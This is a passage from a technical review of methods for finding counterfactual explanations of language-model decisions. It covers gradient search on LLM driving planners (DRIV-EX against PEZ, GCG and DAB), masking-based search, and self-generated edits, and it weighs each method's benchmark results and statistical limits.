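Suppose the embedding of "98" points at 0° and that of "93" at 40°. The soft embedding starts at 0°, and each update turns it 6° towards "93". After three updates it is at 18° and still projects to "98", so the text has not changed. The fourth update takes it to 24°, past the midpoint, and the text now contains "93". The soft embedding accumulates small updates that would be lost if the search rounded it to a token after every step.

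This loop is nearly the same as PEZ, the prompt-search method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023). The loop's weakness is that the nearest token may make no sense in context, since nothing in the loss requires a speed to remain a number. DRIV-EX therefore has a second model, F, rewrite the scene description with a bias towards the projected tokens, rather than offering the projected text itself as the explanation. F is the fluency model that also supplies the minimum fluency score.

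At position i, F assigns a logit lᵢ(v) to each token v, a score that increases with the token's probability. DRIV-EX measures how far v is from the projected token,

bᵢ(v) = ‖v − xᵢ‖²

and subtracts a multiple of this distance from the logit. The multiple is w · rᵢ, where rᵢ = ‖lᵢ‖ / ‖bᵢ‖ puts the distances on the same scale as the logits and w sets the strength of the bias. The token with the highest resulting score goes into the new description. This works only because F and the planner come from the same base model and so share a vocabulary.

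The next table uses invented numbers and fixes w · rᵢ at 3 for simplicity. The original speed starts with "98", and the soft embedding now projects to "93".

| | "98" | "93" | "fog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit from the fluency model | 5.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| Penalty for distance from "93" | 1.8 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Score | 3.2 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| Penalty for distance from the original "98" | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Final score | 3.2 | 3.4 | −7.2 |

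The bias is strong enough to make F write "93", although without it F would score "98" slightly higher. If the soft embedding had projected to "fog" instead, the final scores would have been 1.4 for "98", 0.4 for "93" and −4.2 for "fog", and F would have restored the original number.

The second penalty in the table is one of three ways in which DRIV-EX keeps the edit close to the original:

- *Bias* applies the same distance penalty a second time, measured from the original token, with its own weight.
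- *Loss* adds λ · (1 − average cosine similarity between the projected and original embeddings) to the loss, so the gradient also pulls back towards the original.
- *Proj* allows each soft embedding to project only to one of the K tokens nearest to the original one. Cardiel and colleagues settled on K = 50.

The search continues from the soft embeddings rather than the rewritten description, and each of its 15 iterations yields one more candidate. At the end, DRIV-EX returns the candidate most similar to the original scene among those that make the target digit the most probable. If no candidate flips the decision, it returns the one that gives the target digit the highest probability.

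### Keeping the prefix up to date

The loss requires a prefix, and the published pseudocode never rewrites it. If the search starts with the original "Thought" text, the scene gradually moves away from the one the text describes. The gradient then points towards scenes that would make the planner contradict its old text, which may require a larger or stranger edit than one that also changes the text.

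The remedy is to run the planner on each rewritten description up to the decision token and use the new prefix in the next loss. The decision token has to be found again each time, because an added or missing feature line moves it. The planner's prefixes are short, so 15 refreshes take little compute. For a model that reasons over thousands of tokens, one might refresh only every few iterations. Each refresh also changes the loss function, so an edit that lowered the loss with the old prefix can raise it with the new one. The search should therefore keep every candidate that has flipped the decision after a new prefix, not just the latest.

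*GREATERPROMPT* (2025), a toolkit for improving prompts, already follows this order. A small model first writes its reasoning, then the toolkit computes the loss from the probabilities of the final answer and propagates the gradient back to the prompt tokens. The toolkit is designed to find one prompt that works well across a set of tasks, but the order of steps doesn't depend on that goal.

A fresh prefix makes the loss accurate for the current scene, but the gradient still treats the prefix as fixed. Differentiating the decision probability shows what is missing:

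∇P(d | x) = Σₚ P(p | x) · [ ∇P(d | p, x) + P(d | p, x) · ∇log P(p | x) ]

The left term in the brackets is the effect on the decision after a given prefix, and DRIV-EX follows only this term. The right term makes prefixes that lead to the target decision more likely. For a small step towards Edit B, all of the gain comes from the right term.

An auditor can estimate both terms by sampling prefixes for the current input, since the weights give the gradient of log P(p | x) for any finished text. The estimate is noisy. If none of the sampled prefixes leads to the target decision, it also gives little information about how to make such a prefix more likely. The fictional planner writes "overtake" in one run out of ten on the original input, so a few dozen samples would be enough.

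One can also send the gradient through the generated text. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) does this by replacing each generated token with an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, which varies smoothly. The method edits a model's hidden states, not its input. In one failure, it changed "his own bag" to "her own bag" in a sentence about a boy, and the next sentence began with "She", but the subject of the first sentence remained "the boy". According to the paper, the gradient can fade when the words that have to change together are several tokens apart. In the driving template, dozens of tokens can separate a speed from the digit.

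For this planner, the search could use less compute. The planner writes the manoeuvre on the potential-behaviour line before it writes the digit, so the search could target the first word on that line that differs between manoeuvres. The prefix would then contain only the feature lines, and the loss would no longer favour a digit that contradicts the manoeuvre already written. A complete run on the edited input would still be needed to confirm the digit.

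### The test on dangerous scenes

Cardiel and colleagues tested DRIV-EX on scenes where a planner had chosen a safe manoeuvre and an edit might push it into a dangerous one. Out of 24,000 validation scenes, they identified 809 in which the recorded manoeuvre would lead to a collision within four seconds if speeds stayed constant. For each planner, they kept the scenes where it had predicted a safe manoeuvre. This left 75 scenes for Llama3-8B, 49 for Mistral-7B and 90 for Qwen2.5-7B. The target was the recorded manoeuvre, which in 204 of the 214 cases required the planner to switch from keeping its lane to changing it.

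These planners are trained to predict the recorded manoeuvre, so the planner got every test scene wrong. It may already have been close to the target decision in these scenes, in which case flips would be harder to find in ordinary ones.

An edited input counted as a success if it met three conditions:

- The target digit ranked first at the decision step.
- Every edited item still fitted the template, which means that vehicle types were "car" or "truck", positions were among the eight allowed ones, and numbers were within the range of the training data.
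- The edited scene had a BERTScore of at least 0.95 with the original.

BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by comparing another language model's embeddings of their tokens. Cardiel and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.95 from their own data. Two random scenes with the same number of vehicles scored 0.864 on average, and a scene with one changed item scored 0.989 against its original, so the threshold leaves room for a few changes. The score compares wording rather than physics. For example, changing a sideways velocity from −0.4 to −4.0 alters very little text but describes a quite different movement.

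The DRIV-EX paper compares its method with PEZ, GCG and DAB. GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token, tries several hundred of them and keeps the best. DAB samples new tokens, partly guided by the gradient, and then has a fluency model rewrite the text, much as DRIV-EX does. The "adapted" versions of PEZ and DAB add one of DRIV-EX's proximity terms.

| Method | Flips, Llama 3 | Fits template, Llama 3 | Similar enough, Llama 3 | Success, Llama 3 | Success, Mistral | Success, Qwen2.5 |
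|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIV-EX | 64.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 69.4% | 34.4% |
| GCG | 98.7% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| PEZ, adapted | 97.3% | 49.3% | 86.7% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 30.0% |
| PEZ | 97.3% | 45.3% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
| DAB, adapted | 46.7% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 41.3% | 38.8% | 24.4% |
| DAB | 100.0% | 86.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 24.5% | 7.8% |

### Why fewer flips gave more explanations

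On Llama 3, PEZ flipped the decision in 73 of the 75 scenes and DRIV-EX in only 48. But 46 of DRIV-EX's flips also met the other two conditions, compared with 34 of PEZ's. PEZ kept the template intact in those 34 scenes and broke it in the other 41.

PEZ follows only the gradient, and the easiest way to change a planner's decision is often to add something to the description that does not belong there. In DRIV-EX, the fluency model and the original text can override the gradient, which removes most of the nonsense but also some edits that would have worked. The two versions of DAB show the same trade-off. Without the additional pull towards the original text, DAB flips every decision but drifts too far from the scene in two-thirds of cases. With the pull, it always follows the template but flips fewer than half of the decisions.

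This trade-off is good for explanation, because an auditor who runs PEZ would have to discard 39 of its 73 flips for breaking the template. DRIV-EX's failures are easy to spot, since it usually returns an edit that does not flip the decision. Such a failure does not mean that the scene has no counterfactual explanation. PEZ's high flip rate does not show that one exists either, because the flip may depend on nonsensical text in the edit.

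We can be more confident that DRIV-EX leads than about the size of its lead. With 75 scenes, each success rate has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and DRIV-EX beat GCG by only two scenes on Llama 3. The evidence against GCG is stronger on the other two planners, where its success rate was less than half that of DRIV-EX. GCG also used about five times as much compute. It ran for only six iterations. If each iteration replaces one token, GCG could change at most six tokens, which would explain why all of its edits on Llama 3 stayed similar to the original.

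The results also depend on how well the researchers set up the competing methods. In the February version of the paper, the best competitor on the Mistral planner succeeded in 42.9% of scenes. In the April version, adapted PEZ succeeds in 57.1%. DRIV-EX succeeds in 69.4% in both versions, so its lead fell from 26.5 to 12.3 percentage points.

Extra compute helps DRIV-EX more than the other methods. PEZ does well with little compute and then hardly improves, probably because it finds its best candidates early, before further updates degrade the text. GCG gains little after its third iteration. DRIV-EX overtakes all of them by its fifteenth iteration, so there is less reason to choose it if only a few iterations are possible.

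### Proximity and unneeded changes

Cardiel and colleagues measured the effect of the three proximity terms by adding them to a version of DRIV-EX that had only the fluency model and the bias towards the projected tokens. All of these runs used Llama 3.

| Proximity terms | Similar enough | Success | Success with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Bias | 93.3% | 54.7% | 45.3% |
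| Proj | 74.7% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Loss | 90.7% | 58.7% | 50.7% |
| All three | 96.0% | 61.3% | 56.0% |

Adding the Loss term raises the number of successes from 39 to 44, and adding Bias and Proj as well raises it to 46. Proj on its own reduces the successes by one and lowers the similarity, which is odd for a term that restricts each token to neighbours of the original. Cardiel and colleagues infer a synergy because the best combination includes Proj, but they did not publish a run with only Bias and Loss, so the table doesn't show whether Proj contributes anything to that combination.

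Even a close edit may contain changes that aren't needed to flip the decision. After the search, an optional refinement step looks for them by dividing the changes into groups of neighbouring tokens and restoring the original text in every combination of groups, which gives 2ᵍ combinations for g groups. DRIV-EX changes 2.8 groups per scene on average for Llama 3, or about seven combinations, few enough for the planner to evaluate in one batch. For the truck whose own speed went up while the speed of the car alongside went down, there would be four combinations: keep both changes, either one alone, or neither. An edit with 12 separate changes would need 4,096 evaluations.

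Refinement raised the success rate from 61.3% to 65.3% on Llama 3, from 69.4% to 75.5% on Mistral and from 34.4% to 55.6% on Qwen2.5. The share of flips also rose, by 12.2 percentage points on Qwen2.5. Some of the changes must have made the target decision less likely, because restoring original text otherwise moves the scene back towards one that did not flip. These changes may come from the rewriting step, in which the fluency model can alter a number for reasons unrelated to the planner.

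The large gain on Qwen2.5 suggests that the main search leaves many unnecessary changes in its edits. The gain also makes the methods harder to compare, because Cardiel and colleagues report refined results only for DRIV-EX. PEZ and GCG fail mostly on the template, and some of their misplaced tokens may be just as unnecessary. A fair comparison would apply the same refinement to every method.

With the clutter removed, the edits from different scenes can be compared. The three planners are almost equally accurate, but the search changed different parts of their scenes. To produce a right lane change that ended in a collision, the search mostly changed the vehicle's own sideways velocity for Llama 3. For Mistral it also often changed the positions of surrounding vehicles, and for Qwen2.5 their speeds and distances. The planner based on Llama 3 strongly favored left lane changes when its vehicle's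 forward speed was above 97 km/h. Cardiel and colleagues suggest that it learned this from overtaking vehicles in the training data, which tend to be fast.

These patterns are useful leads, but the last one is based on eight edits. How often a search changes a token also depends on the search. It can easily change a number whose neighbours in embedding space are other numbers, but it may leave a word with no suitable neighbours unchanged even if the planner relies on that word. A direct test would vary only the forward speed across many scenes and count the planner's decisions.

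### Limits of the evidence

Cardiel and colleagues tuned every method's settings on the same 75 Llama 3 scenes they used to report results. They explain that splitting such a small set would have made the estimates too noisy, and that an explanation method should work as well as possible on the data it has to explain. The second reason is fair for an auditor with a fixed set of incidents, but the Llama 3 figure probably overstates how well DRIV-EX would do on new scenes. Cross-validation, which tunes on some of the scenes, tests on the rest and repeats this with different splits, would have avoided the problem while still using all 75 scenes.

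They reused the same settings for the other two planners as a check on overfitting, but the scenes overlap heavily with the Llama 3 set. Only 4 of Mistral's 49 scenes and 21 of Qwen2.5's 90 were not in that set. DRIV-EX also has more settings than PEZ, so there are more ways to fit it to the test scenes. The reported best weight for the main bias is 8, which is outside the listed search range of 1 to 6.

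The template makes several steps easier in ways that a loan application written as a letter would not. It shows which tokens may change, lets a program check whether an edit is sensible, and supplied 144,000 similar descriptions for training the fluency model.

The edited input must also have the same number of tokens as the original. DRIV-EX can slow down a car in the next lane, but it cannot remove the car or add another. It therefore cannot produce the explanation "You would have changed lanes if the left side had been empty", although a driver might find that the most natural one. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, even a change from 98 to 102 km/h is impossible because it adds a token.

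All three planners have seven or eight billion parameters, and the researchers ran them with weights compressed to 8 bits. Testing and tuning the search methods still took about 5,000 GPU hours, most of them for tuning. A single search takes far less compute, but every iteration requires a backward pass through the whole model. Outsiders cannot run the search on most commercial models, because the providers keep the weights private.

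### Free text and reasoning models

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested gradient search on ordinary prose. One task has 500 short stories. In each story, the method may rewrite one sentence to make a different word the likely continuation. That word comes immediately after the story, so there is no generated text in between that the edit could make outdated.

Their starting point was Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which proposes token replacements in the same way as GCG but also rewards fluent text. For a text of n tokens, it tries to maximise

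f(x) + (λ/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ

Here f(x) is the logit of the target word minus that of the original word, and pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to token i. EPO runs with many values of λ at once and keeps the best text for each, so the user gets texts ranging from the most effective to the most natural.

In one story, a hiker called Max checks the weather forecast, packs extra water and reaches the summit "triumphant". To make "injured" more likely, EPO produced an edit in which he checked the weather meticulously "yet chose unsuitable gear". This is a good counterfactual explanation. In another story, economists call a politician's healthcare plan "sound". To make "rash" more likely, EPO produced a string of words that included "shingles" and "fever headache". The edit worked by making "rash" more likely as a skin condition, so it explains nothing about the plan. On the driving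 template, a simple check would have caught this kind of failure.

Graham and colleagues measured fluency by cross-entropy, the average of −log pᵢ, and accepted values between 3 and 9. Human ratings of a sample of texts agreed closely with this measure. None of GCG's rewritten sentences fell within the range, and EPO's were more fluent. But EPO often got stuck because it changes one token at a time. Getting from one sensible sentence to another may require changing several tokens, and every sentence in between is worse. In a variant called EPO-Assist, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 iterations, which allows larger changes and gave a modest improvement.

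GPT-4o working alone did better than any of the gradient methods on these stories. It had no access to the other model's weights or gradients, but it saw the whole story and the target word, which EPO-Assist did not show it. The task suits GPT-4o because a capable writer can guess what would make a hiker's injury likely. Gradients are more useful when the decision depends on something a sensible reader would not guess, such as the planner's reaction to a small sideways velocity.

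Recent gradient-based work on models that reason at length tends to edit something other than the input. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) optimises the reasoning text and describes prompt optimisation as a separate, complementary line of research. Applied to a decision, its method would change the reasoning that precedes the decision and keep the input the same. The result could show what reasoning leads to the target decision, but an applicant cannot act on it, and the model may hardly ever generate that reasoning for that input.

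*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) takes pairs of prompts, one with and one without some intervention, and trains a small network to change the model's internal activations for one prompt so that the output probabilities match those for the other. It measures success as 1 − L/D, where D is the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities before the activations are changed and L is the average divergence afterwards. A value of 1 means that changing the activations fully reproduces the effect of changing the prompt. The method computes these probabilities on fixed responses, so it shares the limits of a fixed-prefix test. It also needs the edited prompt at the outset, so another method must find the edit first. It could then help explain how that edit works inside the model.

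## Searching by masking text or by asking the model

Someone who can only send prompts and read the replies can still find an edit by hiding parts of the input and watching how the output changes, or by asking the model what would have changed its decision. Either way, they can check the edit with the regenerated-prefix test.

### Decisions that no single token states

Goethals and colleagues developed the masking approach for outputs such as news stories, in which no token states that the text is toxic or politically slanted. They give four reasons why counterfactual methods for classifiers don't carry over:

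- A language model returns a whole text, while the older methods look for a change in one label or score.
- Most of the older methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but the meaning of a prompt depends on word order and grammar.
- Someone has to choose which pieces of a text to change and what to put in their place, and different choices give different explanations.
- The output can change between runs even without an edit.

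To get a label, they attach a classifier to the end of the system. The language model writes a text y, and the classifier C labels it, for example with 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. They run the prompt x several times and combine the labels, in the simplest case by averaging:

score(x) = [C(y₁) + … + C(yₙ)] / n

With labels of 0 and 1, this average estimates the decision probability, which here is the probability that the model writes a toxic text. The user sets a threshold. An explanation is a set of pieces of the prompt that, when masked, lower the score from above the threshold to below it, if masking only some of them would not.

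For rare behaviour, a threshold works better than requiring the most common decision to change. A prompt that leads to toxic text in 9% of runs already produces harmless text most of the time, so no edit could make harmless text the new majority.

The choice of score and threshold affects what counts as an explanation. Goethals and colleagues ran GPT-2 100 times on the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories varied widely, but their average sentiment was negative. Without "horrible", the average rose above zero, so the word explains the result for someone who wants stories that are positive on average. But GPT-2 still wrote some very negative stories, so the word may not be an explanation for someone who wants such stories to be rare.

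The classifier scores only the model's output. If it also scored the prompt, masking an offensive word there could lower the score without changing the output.

### How the masking search works

The user first divides the prompt into units, which can be words, sentences or whole documents. The algorithm runs the original prompt n times and stops if the score is already below the threshold. Otherwise it replaces one unit at a time with underscores and runs each masked prompt n times. If masking a unit brings the score below the threshold, that unit is an explanation on its own.

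The algorithm then sets those units aside and tries combinations of the others, from smallest to largest. Among combinations of equal size, it starts with the units that lowered the score most when masked alone. Once a combination works, the algorithm skips every larger one that contains it. In the published experiments, the search ended after five explanations or 60 seconds.

In those experiments, Llama 3.1 8B continued the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" with a right-leaning story in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 of 10. Masking any other single word left the count at 5 or more, but masking "after" and "accusation" together also reduced it to 3. For this ten-word headline, the algorithm needs 110 runs before it tries any pairs, and testing all 36 pairs of the remaining nine words would take another 360 runs.

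Goethals and colleagues tried the method on three problems, using Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller OLMo 2 1B:

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | News headlines | Unfinished sentences, some known to lead to toxic text | Long story prompts |
| Unit masked | Word | Word | Sentence |
| Runs per version of the prompt | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Threshold | 5 of 10 stories right-leaning | 5 of 100 outputs toxic | Average sentiment of zero |
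| Explanations per prompt, Llama | 3.06 | 5.00 | 2.47 |
| Explanations per prompt, OLMo | 4.77 | 4.43 | 2.40 |
| Units per explanation, Llama | 1.12 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| Units per explanation, OLMo | 1.04 | 1.15 | 2.22 |

For political leaning, they also checked whether the explanations held for new headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, such as "lawsuit" and "Netanyahu". From 21,382 unused headlines, they chose the 100 that contained the most of these words. OLMo continued them with right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" and "Israeli prime minister", the rate fell to 31.4%.

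The synonym result is stronger, because headlines that mention Netanyahu may lead to right-leaning stories for reasons unrelated to his name. But the rate fell below that of random headlines, so rewording may itself have had an effect. A control that replaced 20 *other* words would have separated the effect of rewording from the effect of the chosen words.

The sentiment study has such a control. The original story prompts had an average negative sentiment of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations reduced it to 0.28, and paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the reduction therefore came from paraphrasing itself rather than from the choice of sentences. The comparison is somewhat biased against the explanations, because 31.6% of the randomly chosen sentences also appeared in an explanation.

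For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each. Most never led to toxic output, but one did in 27 of 100 runs with Llama. They then had another model write new prompts around five random words. Prompts written around words from the explanations led to toxic output from OLMo 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for words from the most toxic prompts and 0.6% for the original prompts. The gap between 3.0% and 2.3% could easily be chance, given the 100 samples of each kind and the large spread they report.

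Chance also affects individual explanations. OLMo produced toxic text in 6 of 100 runs on one prompt, just above the threshold. If its true rate was 6%, the count would fall below 5 about 28% of the time even if the mask had no effect. The researchers also selected the prompts for their high scores, so these explanations need to be tested on new runs, like any edit picked from many candidates.

### What the gaps do to the input

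For the debate headline, OLMo also wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump", "'Democrat" or "accusation" reduced this to none, and masking "challenges" or "to" reduced it to 1 of 10. These drops are too large to be chance, but "to" has no political content. It is more likely that OLMo writes a different kind of text after any headline with a gap in it, perhaps because it treats the underscores as an exercise to complete.

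The table is further evidence for this. Llama reached the limit of five explanations on every toxicity prompt, and OLMo came close on the headlines, usually with single words. If masking almost any word lowers the score, the list is little help in identifying which words matter. An auditor can check this by masking a few words that should be irrelevant. A word belongs in the explanation only if masking it has a clearly larger effect than masking those.

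A masked prompt has low plausibility, because users seldom send headlines with underscores in them. Goethals and colleagues chose underscores over deletion so the model could tell that something was missing. They got comparable results with special masking tokens, but these also leave a gap. The model may also guess the hidden word from the rest of the text, and then masking understates how much the word matters.

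Even with a perfect mask, a loan applicant can't learn what salary would have been enough. If the bank's model approves her application once her salary is hidden, she learns only that the salary counted against her. Masking is more useful for finding *where* to edit. An auditor can then try realistic values or synonyms there, by hand or with a rewriting model such as Polyjuice, and offer one as the edited input.

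The method may also find no explanation. If a model leans to the right regardless of the prompt, no mask will bring the score below the threshold. Goethals and colleagues regard this result as informative because it suggests the lean comes from the model rather than the prompt's wording. A search that runs out of time also returns nothing, so the auditor should check whether the search finished.

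### When the output classifier is wrong

The explanation covers the language model and the classifier together, and an edit can flip the label by changing the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a share q of the outputs is really toxic. The classifier catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s · q + f · (1 − q)

Suppose the model writes toxic text in 2% of runs both before and after a word is masked, and the classifier catches 90% of it. The classifier also wrongly flags 8% of the harmless stories when the word is in the prompt, because they concern a heated topic, but only 1% when the word is masked and the topic changes. The measured rate then falls from 9.6% to 2.8%, below the 5% threshold, although the model writes toxic text as often as before.

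The same thing could happen with political leaning. If the classifier tends to label any story about Netanyahu as right-leaning, his name will appear in explanations even when the stories are neutral. The synonym test would not necessarily reveal this, since "Israeli prime minister" might affect the classifier differently from the name. Goethals and colleagues assume that an adequate classifier exists and leave the user responsible for its accuracy.

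False alarms distort results most when the behaviour is rare, because most outputs are then harmless and even a low error rate produces many wrong labels. To correct for this, people can label a sample of outputs from both the original and the edited prompt, since the edit can change the error rate. For decisions with a fixed form, such as the digit in the driving template, a short program can read the answer, which removes this source of error.

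### Asking the model for the edit

A self-generated counterfactual takes far fewer runs. The user gives the model an input, gets a decision, and asks the model to revise the input so that its decision would have been different. The user then submits the revised input to check whether the decision changes as the model predicted.

It matters where this last step takes place. If the user continues the same conversation, the model's new answer depends on its old answer and on the request that named the target. This is similar to testing an edit with the old prefix still in place, except that the old text now also contains the desired result. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much difference it makes by testing each edit both ways. Two of their six datasets involve decisions about people. One asks for yes-or-no decisions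 on matters such as loans or medical treatment, and the other asks whether a person described in census data earns more than $50,000. The figures are the percentage of edits that produced the target answer:

| Model | Yes-or-no decisions, new conversation | Yes-or-no decisions, same conversation | Income, new conversation | Income, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
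| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 77 | 67 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 73 | 68 | 99 |
| Mistral 24B | 84 | 90 | 53 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 | 67 | 100 | 100 |

On the income questions, three models agreed with almost all of their own edits while the original conversation was still in view, but with only 53 to 68% of them in a new conversation. On the yes-or-no decisions, keeping the original conversation usually lowered the rate of agreement, so its effect can't be corrected by subtracting a constant. Only a test in a new conversation shows what would happen to an applicant who sent in the revised form, and the other studies of self-generated counterfactuals described here use such a test.

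Validity was lowest on school mathematics problems, in single digits for most models. In one example, a box of sweets ends up weighing 16 pounds, and Llama has to revise the problem so that its answer becomes 25. It changes the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answers 26. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had the models answer without working through the problem, so these failures partly reflect weak mental arithmetic.

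### Edits measured against a known boundary

A valid edit can still be a poor explanation if it changes far more than necessary. For free text, nobody knows the smallest sufficient edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem with inputs so simple that they could collect a model's decision on every possible one. Their income task has only age and education (1,920 combinations), their house-price task has floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600), and their heart-disease task has age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936).

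They asked each of seven models for a decision on every combination, and then, in the same conversation, for a revision that would reverse it. To test the revision, they looked up the decision the model had already made on that combination in a separate conversation. They measured distance as the average change per feature, with each change divided by the feature's full range:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) · Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

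Here p is the number of features. If a model's edit increases a house's size from 3,000 to 5,000 square feet and adds a bedroom, the distance is (2,000/9,500 + 1/4 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.12. If increasing the size to 4,000 square feet would have changed the decision on its own, that smaller edit would have had a distance of about 0.03. The difference, 0.09, is the *excess distance*, which Mayne and colleagues average over valid edits only.

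They used one prompt that simply asked for a revision and another that asked for the smallest one and explained the distance formula. Averaged over the seven models, their results are:

| Task | Valid, no limit on size | Excess distance, no limit | Valid, smallest edit requested | Excess distance, smallest edit requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
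| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the size of the edit was not limited, the models' edits nearly always changed their decisions but were often extreme. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which shows only that it predicts a high price for the largest possible house. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to change the decision. No model found the smallest edit that would change its decision in more than 32% of cases on any task.

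Anyone who knows a boundary only roughly must accept some trade-off between validity and minimality. Suppose a model's best guess is that the boundary is 0.10 away, with a normally distributed error of 0.05. An edit of 0.10 flips the decision half of the time. An edit of 0.20 flips it about 98% of the time but goes about 0.10 too far. With this uncertainty alone, attempts at the smallest valid edit would still flip the decision half of the time. The averages of 20 to 36% suggest that the models also tend to underestimate the distance.

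The small excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look. A small edit is valid only if the original input was already near the boundary, and then it can't overshoot by much.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failures. Unstable decisions were not the main cause, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for the three reasoning models, which picked the closest of four houses in 98 to 100% of trials. The other four models did so in only 58 to 72%.

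They then read 30 chains of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model compared distances correctly, but none of the chains addressed what the model itself would decide, and they often referred to the boundary of some external model. Instructing the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3% and made the edits slightly larger.

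A user can shrink an oversized edit by treating the model's proposal as the starting point for a search, which doesn't rely on the model's knowledge of itself. If o3 changes all four features of a house, the user can apply the refinement step from DRIV-EX and run the model again on each of the 16 combinations of kept and undone changes. The user can then repeatedly halve the remaining changes until the decision returns to the original. With 20 possible floor areas, this takes about five more tests, provided that larger houses always count as more expensive.

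### Larger models and requested reasons

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The models gave one-word answers in two tasks, judging whether a film review was positive and whether one statement follows from another. Each edited text went into a new prompt that contained neither the earlier decision nor the request for an edit.

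Larger models flipped their own decisions much more often. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model did so 4% of the time and the largest 89%, averaged over three ways of asking. Across all settings, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the rate. On the two tasks about people in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study, the larger model did better in four of six pairs, although they wrote that smaller models tend to do better.

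Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its results. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A model can reverse the label of a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which would change the decision of almost any competent reader. A model that can write a positive review can do this without any knowledge of its own decision boundary. With house prices, the boundary differs from model to model, so general knowledge helps less. Testing each edit on other models would show how much of the flip rate reflects self-knowledge.

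Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts support this reading. Their basic prompt for film reviews asks for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, without telling the model that it is that classifier. In another version, the model proposes the edit in the same conversation as its original decision. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, the flip rate was 62% with the basic prompt and 65% with the original conversation, so seeing its earlier decision helped the model only slightly.

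In a third version, the model first lists the words that caused its decision and then edits only those words. This produced the smallest edits in 15 of the 20 combinations, and the edits overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons makes explanations look better while making them less faithful, meaning less likely to flip the decision.

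Their figures only partly support the conclusion about faithfulness. With the list of reasons, the average flip rate was 63%, about the same as with the basic prompt and slightly lower than with the conversation kept. The clearest drop was in the Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, whose flip rates were lower than with the basic prompt on both tasks, by an average of about 6 percentage points. The largest Llama model did better with the list on film reviews and equally well on the other task.

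An edit's overlap with the words people mark as evidence should be considered separately, since a model can rely on words that no person would mark. An edit that matches the human evidence may be more convincing, but that doesn't establish that readers can use it to predict the model's behavior. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, 2025) found that readers made better predictions for summaries than for medical suggestions.

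### Cost, access and long reasoning

| | Masking | Asking the model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts and outputs | Prompts and outputs, from a model that can follow the request | The model's weights |
| Cost of finding an edit | Often hundreds of complete runs | One decision and one request | Repeated backward passes, plus a run for each new prefix |
| Typical failure | An effect of the gap or of the classifier | An edit that is much too large, or too small to flip the decision | Text that makes no sense |

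Asking the model takes the least compute to get a first candidate, and it produces readable text. It is least reliable when the model's decision depends on something a sensible reader wouldn't expect, which is often what an auditor wants to find. Masking can find such a dependence because it tests every unit, including those that look irrelevant. It also works on models that can't produce explanations of their own decisions, which may include a driving planner trained only to fill in a template.

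The masking algorithm needs only the final output, so in principle it works unchanged on models that reason at length. The user should apply the output classifier only to the final answer, because a model may consider a harmful option in its reasoning and then reject it. But long reasoning requires much more computation. Masking 33 units one at a time, with ten runs for each version and ten for the original, takes 340 runs. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per run, it generates 1.7 million tokens before the search masks any pair of units. The 60-second limit would end such a search almost immediately. Goethals and colleagues tested only short continuations from small models, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well masking would work on reasoning models.

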